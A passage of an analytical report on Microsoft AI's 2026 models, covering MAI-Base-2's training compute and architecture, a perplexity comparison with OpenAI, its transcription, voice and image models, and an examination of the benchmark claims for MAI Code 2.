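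Microsoft's comparison with Anthropic and OpenAI was also slightly out of date. It used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but on 31 May 2026, two days before Microsoft's announcement, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 led the ranking by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, according to lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026). MAI-Thinking-1 trailed both older models on every test in the table where they had a score.

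In June 2026, Microsoft had not reached the state of the art, and it acknowledged in its technical report that MAI-Thinking-1 "does not lead the field". But unlike in April, it had a language model that came close to Sonnet 4.6, and its own team had carried out every stage of the training. Outsiders had little chance to check the results at first, because Microsoft offered the model only in a private preview. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* noted that nobody had yet published an independent evaluation. By 12 August, the model was in public preview on Foundry.

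## What did MAI-Base-2 add in October 2026?

MAI-Base-2, Microsoft AI's new base model, was the first big test of what the company calls its "hill-climbing machine", a process for making each model better than the last. In its June technical report, Microsoft AI argued that progress depends more on this process than on any single model. MAI-Base-2 has almost three times as many parameters as MAI-Base-1 and took nearly four times as much compute to train. Microsoft claims that it also learned far more from each unit of compute. On a test that OpenAI designed, it came close to the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft announced it before finishing post-training, so customers could not yet use it.

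Microsoft AI (2026) announced MAI-Base-2 on 15 October. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active, and was trained on 50 trillion tokens, 18% of them from images. Pre-training took 38 days in August and September on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*.

| | MAI-Base-1 | MAI-Base-2 |
|---|---|---|
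| Total parameters | 962 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters | 34.7 billion (3.6%) | 80 billion (2.9%) |
| Pre-training tokens | 30 trillion | 50 trillion |
| GB200 GPUs | 8,192 | 16,000 |
| Pre-training time | About 21 days | 38 days |
| Estimated pre-training compute | 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations | 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations |

### How much computing did it take?

The estimates in the last row again allow six operations per active parameter per token. For MAI-Base-2:

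6 × 80 billion × 50 trillion = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

That is 3.8 times as much as for MAI-Base-1. GPU time provides a check that doesn't depend on the number of parameters or tokens. Running 16,000 GPUs for 38 days comes to 14.6 million GPU-hours, about 3.9 times the 3.8 million productive GPU-hours that MAI-Base-1 needed. The two ratios are almost the same, so Microsoft's figures are consistent.

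The comparison slightly understates the new model's efficiency, since its 38 days presumably include time lost to faults. Counting lost time, MAI-Base-1 took 4.2 million GPU-hours, so each GPU would have done about 10% more work per hour on MAI-Base-2. The comparison is approximate because the six-operations rule leaves out some of the work of the attention steps, and MAI-Base-1's mid-training would add about 12% to its total.

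At the growth rate Suleyman gave for frontier training compute, a 3.8-fold increase takes about nine months. Microsoft announced the two models only four and a half months apart, so it was at least not falling further behind in the size of its training runs.

It is harder to say how far behind Microsoft started, because the leading American companies don't publish their training compute. If Suleyman is right that MAI-Base-2 took a quarter of the compute of GPT-5.6's base model, OpenAI used roughly 10²⁶ operations to train that model.

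In a rough comparison by chips, Microsoft's 16,000 GB200s have about the peak performance of 40,000 H100s, less than a sixtieth of what Epoch AI projected for the largest training run in late 2027. Even if that projection is several times too high, MAI-Base-2 was not one of the "very largest scale" runs that Suleyman said in April were beyond Microsoft.

### Training on images from the start

Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 on text and code, and added images throughout pre-training for MAI-Base-2. The images made up about 9 trillion tokens, and the other 41 trillion or so were text and code, over a third more than MAI-Base-1 was trained on.

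Developers usually feed a picture to a language model by cutting it into small squares and converting each square into a list of numbers, in the same format the model uses for a word. The model can then process pictures and words in the same layers. When it processes a caption, for example, its attention steps can use the part of the picture that the caption describes.

The cheaper method is to finish a text model first, then attach a separate image-reading network and connect the two with a shorter round of training. This is unlikely to harm the text model much, but most of its parameters were learned without images, and it receives only what the attached network passes on, which may leave out small print or the exact position of a label. A model that trains on images from the start can learn how layout affects meaning. For example, a number in a table means little without its row and column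 headings, and a button on a screen often makes sense only with the text beside it. Microsoft has more use for this than most companies because its customers work with spreadsheets, slides and scanned documents, and it wants agents that can operate ordinary software.

Images also provide more training data, which helps in subjects such as mathematics where good text is scarce. A textbook diagram may teach a model something that rereading the text would not.

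The drawback is that training on images takes a lot of computation. If an image token takes as much as a text token, Microsoft used about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations on images, around 70% of what it used for all of MAI-Base-1's pre-training. Training on images also leaves less of the model's capacity for text. Microsoft is betting that customers will value a model that understands pictures more than one that is slightly better at text.

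### Experts in every layer

MAI-Base-2 has experts in every layer, whereas MAI-Base-1 alternated expert layers with dense ones. Le Monde Informatique reports that this was practical because Microsoft had raised the utilisation of its expert layers from 24% to 35%. Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum arithmetic speed that goes into useful work.

Expert layers waste time partly because the router sends more tokens to some experts than to others. Suppose eight GPUs each hold some of the experts, and the router sends 100 tokens to each of seven GPUs but 200 to the eighth. The seven finish early and wait for the eighth. Together the GPUs process 900 tokens in the time they could have processed 1,600, so they work at 56% of capacity even if nothing else slows them down. Memory also causes delays, because a GPU has to load an expert's parameters whether it uses them for one token or a thousand.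 Microsoft improved both how it handles memory and how it divides the work among experts.

Raising utilisation from 24% to 35% lets the expert layers do 46% more work in the same time. In Microsoft's earlier tests, putting experts in every layer had lost to the alternating layout mainly because it ran slowly on the hardware, so this gain may have removed nearly all of its disadvantage. The alternating layout would also have become faster, but by less, because it has half as many expert layers.

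### A new optimiser

Microsoft also changed the optimiser, the rule for adjusting the model's parameters after each batch of examples. It replaced AdamW, the usual choice, with Muon, which is meant to make training more stable and efficient. AdamW sets the size of each parameter's adjustment separately, using that parameter's gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the parameter changed slightly.

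Muon treats parameters as groups. Most of a model's parameters belong to matrices, large grids of numbers that transform one list of numbers into another. The proposed change to a matrix, G, is a combination of independent directions, each with its own strength. Mathematicians write this as:

G = U S Vᵀ

U and V contain the directions, and S contains their strengths. A few directions are usually much stronger than the rest. If two directions had strengths of 10 and 0.1, a simple update would move the matrix 100 times as far in the first as in the second. Muon uses U Vᵀ instead, which keeps the directions but makes their strengths equal. This gives more influence to patterns that rarely appear in the data and so produce only weak directions.

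Calculating U, S and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very quickly. But Muon needs the whole matrix. A GPU that stores one slice of a matrix can update that slice alone with AdamW, whereas Muon requires GPUs holding different slices to exchange them first. On 16,000 GPUs, this could easily cancel out the benefit, so Microsoft had to make several changes to Muon to limit this traffic.

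### How much compute did Microsoft save?

Microsoft says MAI-Base-2 is between 6.3 and 12.7 times as compute-efficient as MAI-Base-1. That is a much larger gain than the 69% Microsoft achieved while refining the earlier model's recipe.

If the claim is right, Microsoft could now train a model as good as MAI-Base-1 with 5 × 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations. At the speed of the MAI-Base-2 run, that would take 19 to 38 hours on the same 16,000 GPUs. Microsoft used part of the gain to train a larger model instead of saving the money, which makes sense for a company trying to catch up.

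Microsoft also compared MAI-Base-2 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, which Ehsan (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*, describes as the best open base model. By Microsoft's measurements, MAI-Base-2 needs between 4.2 and 12.3 times fewer operations to reach a similar level on several evaluations. At a staff meeting on the day of the announcement, Suleyman said that Microsoft's model required a twelfth of DeepSeek's computation, which is the most favourable end of that range. At the other end, it would require nearly a quarter.

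Microsoft almost certainly used more compute to train MAI-Base-2 than DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro has about 49 billion active parameters, so DeepSeek would have had to train it on more than 80 trillion tokens to use as much compute. Microsoft's figures are for the compute its recipe would need to equal DeepSeek's results, and Microsoft kept training well past that point.

MAI-Base-2 also beat every open-weight model Microsoft tested, including models from the Kimi, Qwen and MiMo families. This is progress, because DeepSeek V4 Pro had beaten MAI-Base-1, though a model with so much more training compute ought to win.

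The exact savings are less certain. The largest saving in the DeepSeek range is nearly three times the smallest, so the result depends heavily on what the test measures. Microsoft used its own test sets and kept them out of the training data, which prevents the model from memorising the answers. But a team that spends months choosing changes that lower the loss on a particular kind of text will gradually suit its recipe to that text, and DeepSeek's engineers had no chance to do the same for Microsoft's tests. Even the smallest claimed saving would be impressive, however, and a modest bias in the tests would not remove it.

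### The comparison with OpenAI

At the same staff meeting, Suleyman said Microsoft now had a base model that was stronger than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had been trained with a quarter of the compute. Business Insider reported the remarks, and 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026) relayed them in Chinese. Suleyman said Microsoft had privately tested its model against several of OpenAI's, including one code-named Spud, which powers GPT-5.6. He based the comparison on technical information Microsoft has about OpenAI's models. Microsoft declined to comment on the report, and OpenAI did not respond.

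Suleyman is better placed than most rivals to know how OpenAI trained its models, since Microsoft has a licence to them. But he was speaking to his own staff, and outsiders could not check either part of the claim.

Five weeks later, OpenAI published a way to check one of them. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI developers compare their base models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and published OpenAI's results. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted a common measure partly so that companies could agree on safety standards. Suleyman replied the same day by publishing, with OpenAI's permission, MAI-Base-2's score on OpenAI's test set.

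The score is log-perplexity, the same loss that Microsoft used on its scaling ladder, averaged over all the tokens in the text. Perplexity is e raised to that number. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The scores in the table come from *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026), and the perplexities are calculated from them.

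| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 |
| MAI-Base-1 | 0.878 | 2.41 |
| MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 2.27 |
| An OpenAI model that has made breakthroughs in mathematics | About 0.76 | 2.14 |

These small differences accumulate over a long text. MAI-Base-2's advantage of 0.059 over MAI-Base-1 means it gives the correct next token a probability about 6% higher on average. Over a passage of 100 tokens, it assigns the real text about 365 times the probability that MAI-Base-1 does.

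Suleyman wrote that 0.819 put MAI-Base-2 "in the same ballpark" as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. In October he had told employees that Microsoft's model was better. Both statements could be true, since the private tests may have used different texts. But if MAI-Base-2 had clearly done better on OpenAI's test, Suleyman would surely have said so. The two base models are probably about equal, which is a considerable achievement for a team whose previous base model could not match DeepSeek's.

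Using a quarter of the compute is less remarkable than it sounds, because GPT-5.6 was already on sale in July, before Microsoft started training MAI-Base-2, and training methods improve quickly. By Microsoft's measurements, its own recipe became at least six times as efficient between MAI-Base-1 and MAI-Base-2. A fairer comparison would be with whatever OpenAI was training in August and September. By November, OpenAI's newest models scored below 0.8. One of them, at about 0.76, was as far ahead of MAI-Base-2 as MAI-Base-2 was ahead of MAI-Base-1.

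### Is the test fair?

Scores like these depend on the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a paragraph is 20. If the tokeniser splits the paragraph into 25 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.8. If it splits it into 20 longer tokens, the average is 1.0, even though the model predicted the text equally well. Suleyman said that MAI-Base-2 uses OpenAI's tokeniser, so this should not affect the comparison with GPT-5.6, but it may affect the older models in the table. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change of tokeniser after GPT-4. To compare models from companies with different tokenisers, Suleyman suggested dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes.

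Some critics have also objected that OpenAI's test uses code, which favours recent models because developers now train them on more of it. That could help Microsoft, which devoted more than half of MAI-Base-1's training data to code. But Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested open-weight models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and found that the choice of test material made little difference to how well perplexity tracked ability. OpenAI's test set is also small, as the company acknowledges.

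The test puts MAI-Base-2 at a disadvantage in one respect. It measures only how well a model predicts text, so it doesn't directly measure what MAI-Base-2 learned from images, which made up 18% of its training tokens.

### Why a good base model may not make the best product

Pachocki defends perplexity by arguing that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge amount of data, and that later methods mostly put that intelligence to use. A model must be able to follow a proof's argument to predict its last line reliably, and must know how a program works to predict its output. So a lower loss usually means a more capable model.

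But customers don't use base models, and models can improve a lot after pre-training. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's base models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out nearly three years apart, so almost all of the progress in its products over that time came from post-training and from teaching models to reason. Pre-training started to improve again only from GPT-5.3 onwards. If Microsoft had matched GPT-5.2's base model, it might still have ended up with a product no better than GPT-4.

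Ivanov tried to measure this effect in 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and fitted a formula that predicts a finished model's score from its release date and its base model's perplexity. Among models whose base models had the same perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of their progress did not depend on better prediction. Given the uncertainty in the data, that share could be anywhere from 35% to 75%.

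On those figures, two models with identical base models but released six months apart would differ by about 3.5 points, as much as the best open-weight models gain in three months. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models such as OpenAI's. His formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, so perplexity is informative. But when two companies' base models have similar perplexity, as MAI-Base-2 and GPT-5.6 Sol's base do, and their post-training differs, perplexity can't show which company's finished model will score higher.

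Ivanov also gives an extreme example of how perplexity can fail as a measure. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable in every other way, yet it would have infinite perplexity because it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z.

### Post-training and MAI-Base-3

In October Microsoft said that MAI-Base-2 was "currently undergoing post-training". Ehsan noted that Microsoft gave no release date, price or public benchmark results, and warned that an advantage in pre-training can fade during post-training or disappear when a rival releases a better model.

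Microsoft can use self-distillation again to pass on the reasoning that its earlier models learned, so it does not have to begin this stage from nothing. MAI-Base-2 should also solve more problems at the first attempt, which gives reinforcement learning more correct answers to reward. But each attempt will take more computation, because with 80 billion active parameters instead of 35 billion, the model needs about 2.3 times as much for each token it writes. Customers will also have to pay for the extra computation unless the model reaches its answers in fewer tokens.

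Microsoft plans to license the weights to "trusted partners" through Foundry. A partner with the weights could run the model on its own machines and adapt it, which it can't do with GPT or Claude. But few organisations could run it easily. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 13 of Microsoft's Maia 200 chips.

To match OpenAI's best published result of 0.76, the next model, MAI-Base-3, would have to improve on MAI-Base-2 by as much as MAI-Base-2 improved on MAI-Base-1. Microsoft achieved that earlier improvement with 3.8 times as much compute, which it estimates it used 6.3 to 12.7 times as efficiently. Together, those gains are equivalent to using 24 to 49 times as much compute with the old training recipe. Repeating them would probably not be quite enough, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the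 one before.

Microsoft has the hardware to scale up by the same factor again. A training run 3.8 times as large as MAI-Base-2's would need about 61,000 GB200s for 38 days, which is roughly a third of the capacity of the first Fairwater building in Wisconsin. Another sixfold gain in efficiency will be harder to find, because Microsoft has already adopted Muon and put experts in every layer.

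## How far has Microsoft got with images and audio?

Microsoft is much closer to the state of the art in images and audio than in text. In October 2026 one of its models came first in an independent test of live transcription, and in November another narrowly led a ranking of image editors. Its voice models are harder to judge, because most of the published results come from Microsoft.

### Transcription

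A transcription model turns speech into text. The software cuts the sound into very short slices and measures how strong each frequency is in each slice. A neural network then converts those measurements into text, one token at a time. It also uses the surrounding words, so it can choose between "their" and "there".

The usual measure of quality is the word error rate (WER). Testers compare the model's transcript with a correct one and count the words it got wrong, left out or added:

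WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the correct transcript

Suppose a doctor says, "The patient should not take these two tablets before lunch," and the model writes, "The patient should take these two tablets before the launch." It has left out "not", added "the" and replaced "lunch" with "launch". That is three errors in ten words, so the WER is 30%. The measure counts all three errors equally, although only the missing "not" could hurt someone.

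Microsoft released MAI-Transcribe-1 on 2 April 2026, the day Suleyman announced the 2027 goal. Microsoft AI called it the most accurate transcription model in the world across 25 languages in *State of the Art Speech Recognition with MAI-Transcribe-1* (2026). Microsoft based this claim on FLEURS, a public set of recordings of people reading sentences aloud in about 100 languages. The model's average word error rate was 3.8%, according to The Letter Two's *Microsoft Debuts MAI-Transcribe-1 Speech-to-Text Model That Tops Whisper, GPT, Gemini Flash* (2026).

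Microsoft's model had the best average but not the best result in every language. Bloomberg reported that, by Microsoft's account, it was more accurate than rival products in 11 of the 25. The Decoder's *Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-1 runs 2.5x faster than its predecessor* names four rivals: Scribe v2 from the audio company ElevenLabs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 and GPT-Transcribe. Most likely, Microsoft's model beat all four in 11 languages, and at least one of them equalled or beat it in each of the other 14. The Decoder says it led in "most" of the 25, but 11 is less than half. It may have led in more languages than any single rival. It could have had the best average without winning most languages if it was never far behind and each rival did badly in a few.

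Artificial Analysis' *MAI-Transcribe-1* (2026) reported an independent test the same day. Microsoft's model had a word error rate of 3.0% and came fourth, behind Scribe v2 (2.3%), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (2.9%) and Mistral's Voxtral Small (2.9%). Microsoft's own comparison with four rivals left out Gemini 3.1 Pro and Voxtral Small. It included Scribe v2, which did worse than Microsoft's model on FLEURS but made about a quarter fewer errors in Artificial Analysis' test, so the results depend heavily on the choice of recordings.

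Microsoft also promoted the model's efficiency. In *Announcing 3 new world class MAI models, available in Foundry*, Suleyman (2026) wrote that it processed recordings 2.5 times as fast as Azure's existing fast service. He has also claimed that it runs at half the GPU cost, presumably compared with rival models. Later that month, Microsoft reported a smaller gain to investors, equivalent to about 40% less GPU time, though the two figures may have different baselines.

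Later versions covered more languages and placed higher in the ranking. The second and third rows of the table draw on Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026) and *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026).

| Model | Released | Languages | Average WER on FLEURS | Rank on Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-1 | 2 April | 25 | 3.8% | 4th |
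| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | 2 June | 43 | — | 3rd |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | 3 September | 60 | 5.2% | 2nd |

The average WER rose between the first and last rows, but Microsoft had added languages with less recorded speech to learn from, such as Odia, Kazakh and Malayalam, so the rise doesn't mean the model got worse. Microsoft's "most accurate" claim holds on FLEURS but is too broad, since Artificial Analysis ranked the model second. The price fell from $0.36 per hour of audio for the first model to $0.10 for MAI-Transcribe-2, an offer that runs to the end of 2026.

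Microsoft released its first streaming transcription model, MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, on 1 October. Live captions and phone systems need streaming models, which transcribe speech while someone is still talking and correct the text as more words arrive. Microsoft's model ranked first of 38 in Artificial Analysis' streaming test, according to 李's *微软上新三款语音AI模型*, which also lists the rivals' results and prices.

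| Model | WER | Delay after speech ends | Price per 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming (Microsoft) | 2.5% | 0.13 seconds | $9 |
| Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 (SpaceXAI) | 2.7% | 0.49 seconds | — |
| Muse Voice Transcribe (Meta) | 3.1% | 0.16 seconds | About $3 |
| Scribe v2 Realtime (ElevenLabs) | 3.6% | 0.14 seconds | About $6.50 |
| Ink-2 (Cartesia) | 4.0% | 0.07 seconds | About $4 |

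The test uses about eight hours of audio, according to Le Fil IA's *Microsoft AI lance MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, modèle de transcription vocale en temps réel* (2026). That is roughly 70,000 words at a normal pace, so Microsoft's lead over SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is about 140 words. The difference in delay is much larger. But Microsoft's model is not cheap, and a customer who cares mainly about speed or price might reasonably choose Cartesia's or Meta's.

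Microsoft has since released version 2.1 of its transcription model, which had the lowest word error rate on FLEURS across 60 languages, according to Microsoft AI's product page, *MAI Transcribe 2*. It probably came out in November, since The Agile Brand Guide's *Microsoft Expands Its In-House AI Model Lineup at Ignite* (2026) lists transcription among that month's releases.

### Speech and live conversation

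A text-to-speech model does the reverse. It predicts from the text how the speech should sound, including its rhythm and pitch, and then generates the sound wave. Many models can copy a person's voice from a short recording. Listeners can easily understand a voice that sounds flat or artificial, so error rates are not enough to judge quality. Testers often ask people to compare two recordings instead.

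MAI-Voice-1 dates from August 2025, and Microsoft put it on sale in Foundry in April 2026. In June, Suleyman introduced MAI-Voice-2, which spoke 15 languages and gave developers finer control over emotion, according to Microsoft AI. MAI-Voice-2.1 followed on 1 October with 23 languages. A single voice can speak all 23 with a native accent. A faster version, MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash, costs $15 per million characters, compared with $22 for the standard model.

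Microsoft AI's *Bringing Ode Poetry to life with MAI’s audio models* describes Ode Poetry, an app that asks users how they feel and recommends a poem. It speaks in a synthetic copy of the voice of William Sieghart, who compiled the *Poetry Pharmacy* anthologies. MAI-Transcribe turns the user's answer into text, other software chooses a reply and a poem, and MAI-Voice speaks the reply. The app plays the poems from recordings by human readers.

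A developer can replace any model in this chain. Microsoft says that, of its newest pair, the streaming model finishes its transcript 0.13 seconds after the user stops talking, and MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash can generate 45 seconds of speech in 0.15 seconds. The language model between them adds its own delay. A transcript also leaves out the speaker's tone, so the language model may not be able to tell a joke from a complaint.

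A speech-to-speech model avoids this by taking in sound and producing sound directly. A "full-duplex" one can also listen while it speaks, so the user can interrupt it. 钟's *微软测试首款自研全双工AI语音模型MAI Realtime* (2026) reports that Microsoft was testing its first full-duplex model, MAI Realtime, with selected partners in August 2026. It handled 16 languages and could switch between them mid-conversation. gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026) lists MAI Realtime 1 among the models Microsoft released on 17 November.

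Microsoft came late to this kind of model. OpenAI introduced gpt-realtime in August 2025, on the same day Microsoft announced MAI-Voice-1 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI and Microsoft debut new voice models*, 2025). By October 2026 the strongest rival was probably SpaceXAI's Grok Voice 3.0. Riley (2026) reported its lead in *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google on speech-to-speech index*, about five weeks before MAI Realtime 1 came out.

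The best available evidence in Microsoft's favour is a test of Microsoft Realtime Flash 1, which is probably a smaller, cheaper relative of MAI Realtime 1. Microsoft (2026) tested it on τ³-Voice, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, where it averaged 70.9 against 63.7 for OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.1. It led by 16.6 points on telecoms tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks, but trailed by 6.0 on airline tasks. Those three differences average 4.7 points, so the overall lead of 7.2 must come from unequal weights or from other tasks.

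Microsoft ran this test itself and did not publish a score for GPT Live 1, a full-duplex OpenAI model it began offering to Foundry customers in the same announcement. It recommended GPT Live 1 for rich, complex conversations and its own Realtime Flash 1 for high volumes at low cost. That suggests Microsoft doesn't yet consider Realtime Flash 1 the best voice model it sells.

There is also little independent evidence of how good Microsoft's text-to-speech is. When Microsoft released MAI-Voice-2.1, it called its audio models "chart-topping" but named a chart only for transcription. The voices may well be excellent, but speed and price don't show how their quality compares with the best from OpenAI, Google or ElevenLabs.

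### Images

Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to remove it. To create a picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's description. To edit a picture, the model also receives the original and should change only what the user asked it to change.

No picture is the single correct answer to a request, so the main rankings rely on blind votes between pairs of images, as LMArena does for text. The ranking site then gives each model a rating that fits the votes. These are usually Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If models A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), the expected share of votes for A is:

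1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) ÷ 400))

If two models have equal ratings, voters should prefer each half the time. MAI-Image-2.6 was 79 points ahead of MAI-Image-2.5, so voters should prefer the newer model about 61% of the time.

Microsoft's image models have risen quickly in the rankings on Arena, the site formerly called LMArena. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2* reported third place in a ranking of model families. That ranking counts each developer's family once, so more than two individual models may have been ahead. MAI-Image-2.5 came third among individual models on 26 May, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena* (2026). In August, MAI-Image-2.6 reached second place, behind OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, according to 钟's *微软发布MAI-Image-2.6图像生成模型，Arena榜单升至第二* (2026). It also came first in Arena's separate ranking for text inside images, which matters for posters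 and slides.

On 25 August, Artificial Analysis ranked a preview of MAI-Image-2.6 first for editing images and second for creating them from text, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Image-2.6-Preview takes the top image editing rank* (2026). According to Microsoft AI, the model still held those positions on 4 September and was second for both tasks on Arena.

The lead in editing then changed hands twice in less than three months. By 27 October, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst was first and a preview of MAI-Image-2.7 was second with 1,193 points, according to 凤凰网's *微软MAI-Image-2.7-Preview发布，图像编辑AI全球第二* (2026). Microsoft regained first place with the finished MAI-Image-2.7, which had 1,215 points on 16 November, four more than OpenAI's newer GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst, according to 杨's *微软 MAI Image 2.7 登场，用 1/5 价格击败 GPT Image 2.6 登顶* (2026).

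By the formula, a four-point lead means winning about 50.6% of votes. Distinguishing that from an even split would take roughly 30,000 votes directly between the two models, so they are effectively tied. That is still an excellent result for Microsoft, particularly because its model costs about a fifth as much as OpenAI's. Microsoft's costs about $35 per 1,000 images, which implies about $175 for OpenAI's.

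Microsoft was a close second in the September text-to-image rankings, the latest to include one of its models. OpenAI has released at least two image models since then, so Microsoft's current place is uncertain.

Microsoft also claims the best "price-per-Elo" in the world for MAI-Image-2.6. This measure isn't meaningful, because only differences between Elo ratings matter. A website could add 1,000 points to every model's rating without changing any prediction, but that would change each model's price per point and might change their order on that measure.

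### A family of models or one model for everything?

A multimodal model can handle text, images and audio in one network. A user could show it a photograph of a broken bicycle and ask aloud how to fix it, and the model could reply with speech and a diagram. It would keep details that a chain of separate models might lose, such as the speaker's tone, and what it learned from text would help it draw and speak. But even a simple transcription job may then have to run on a large, expensive network.

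Microsoft has separate models for different abilities, which Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* calls "a multimodal ecosystem". An application that needs several of these abilities has to pass its data from one model to another. In November Microsoft AI still listed its Transcribe, Voice, Realtime, Image and Thinking models as separate products. MAI Realtime 1 goes some way towards a combined model, since it both understands and produces speech.

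This arrangement has worked well for Microsoft's own products. The teams can improve the image model without retraining anything else, and small specialised models are cheap to run. By July, according to Microsoft AI, MAI-Image-2.5-Flash was cutting GPU costs in PowerPoint by up to 84% compared with GPT-Image-2, and MAI-Voice-2-Flash was cutting them by up to 89% in Microsoft's call-centre software. Typical savings are probably smaller. MAI-Transcribe-1.5 was also in use in Dragon Copilot, which 170,000 medical providers use. In Microsoft's tests, the model halved the error rate in transcribing speech and identifying languages.

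A family of models can meet the 2027 goal if together they cover enough, because Suleyman did not promise a single model. The clearest gap is in understanding images. MAI-Image can use a reference picture when it generates a new one, but answering questions about a chart or a scanned contract requires a language model that accepts images as input. MAI-Thinking-1's base model had no images in its training data, and MAI-Base-2, which did, was still in post-training in October.

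Microsoft's November list has no video model. Video wasn't part of the goal as Bloomberg reported it, so Microsoft could meet the goal without one. It is less clear whether the goal includes music, because "audio" could cover it. All of Microsoft's audio models are for speech, and the version of MAI Realtime that it tested in August could not sing or produce sound effects.

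## How close are Microsoft's models to the best ones?

Microsoft is roughly two to four months behind the leading companies in everyday programming and at least ten months behind in general-purpose text models. Both estimates depend heavily on Microsoft's own test results. The lag is longer for general-purpose models because Microsoft has released several coding and security models since June but no successor to MAI-Thinking-1.

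### Where the frontier stands

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis ranked them first and second. Google's strongest models are in its Gemini 4 family. Comparisons can be out of date within weeks because the leading companies replace their models so often. Anthropic and OpenAI released five models between them in the first three weeks of September, according to Morph's *Best AI Model for Coding (September 2026)* (2026).

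Artificial Analysis (2026) published a ranking on 27 October, shortly before the latest releases. Its Intelligence Index combines nine tests and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general ability. About 60% of the index uses private questions or answers, which makes it harder for developers to train models on the test.

| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $10.04 |
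| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | — |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | — |

Artificial Analysis did not mention a Microsoft model when it announced these results.

Microsoft's strongest general text model is MAI-Thinking-1. When the company announced seven new models at its Ignite conference on 17 November, Microsoft AI still listed MAI-Thinking-1 as its model for complex reasoning, and no finished general model built on MAI-Base-2 had appeared. Three of the seven were for programming and security, and Microsoft compared them directly with models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

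### The claims for MAI Code 2

Microsoft says that MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's coding quality at about 40% of the price, and 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's at 5% of the price. It measures quality as the average share of tasks completed on four coding tests, which was 63.2% for MAI Code 2, 64.1% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 65.3% for Opus 5.5. *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives the separate test scores for MAI Code 2 and Opus 5.5, all from Microsoft's own runs.

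| Test | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6% | 78.7% | +5.9 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2% | 69.0% | +4.2 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 52.0% | 56.0% | −4.0 |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1% | 57.5% | −14.4 |
| Average | 63.2% | 65.3% | −2.1 |

FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition, tests whether the people who maintain a software project would accept the model's change. SWE-Atlas, from the data company Scale AI, includes a section of technical questions about software.

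According to TrustList's *MAI Code 2* (2026), Microsoft ran the models in GitHub Copilot's command-line tool without subagents, which are extra copies of a model that take on parts of a job. Microsoft also asked 258 people to compare web interfaces without knowing which model had built them. The participants preferred MAI Code 2's work to one rival's 64% of the time.

### How 96% can hide a large gap

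Suppose a test has 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. Two models solve all the easy tasks, but the stronger one solves 10 of the hard ones and the weaker one solves 6. Their totals are 90 and 86, so the weaker model gets 96% of the stronger one's score while solving only 60% as many hard tasks.

Microsoft's average similarly hides a gap. MAI Code 2 beat Opus 5.5 on the two tests where Opus scored highest and lost on the two where Opus scored lowest. On SWE-Atlas it reached only 75% of Opus's score, but its two wins made up for most of that loss in the average.

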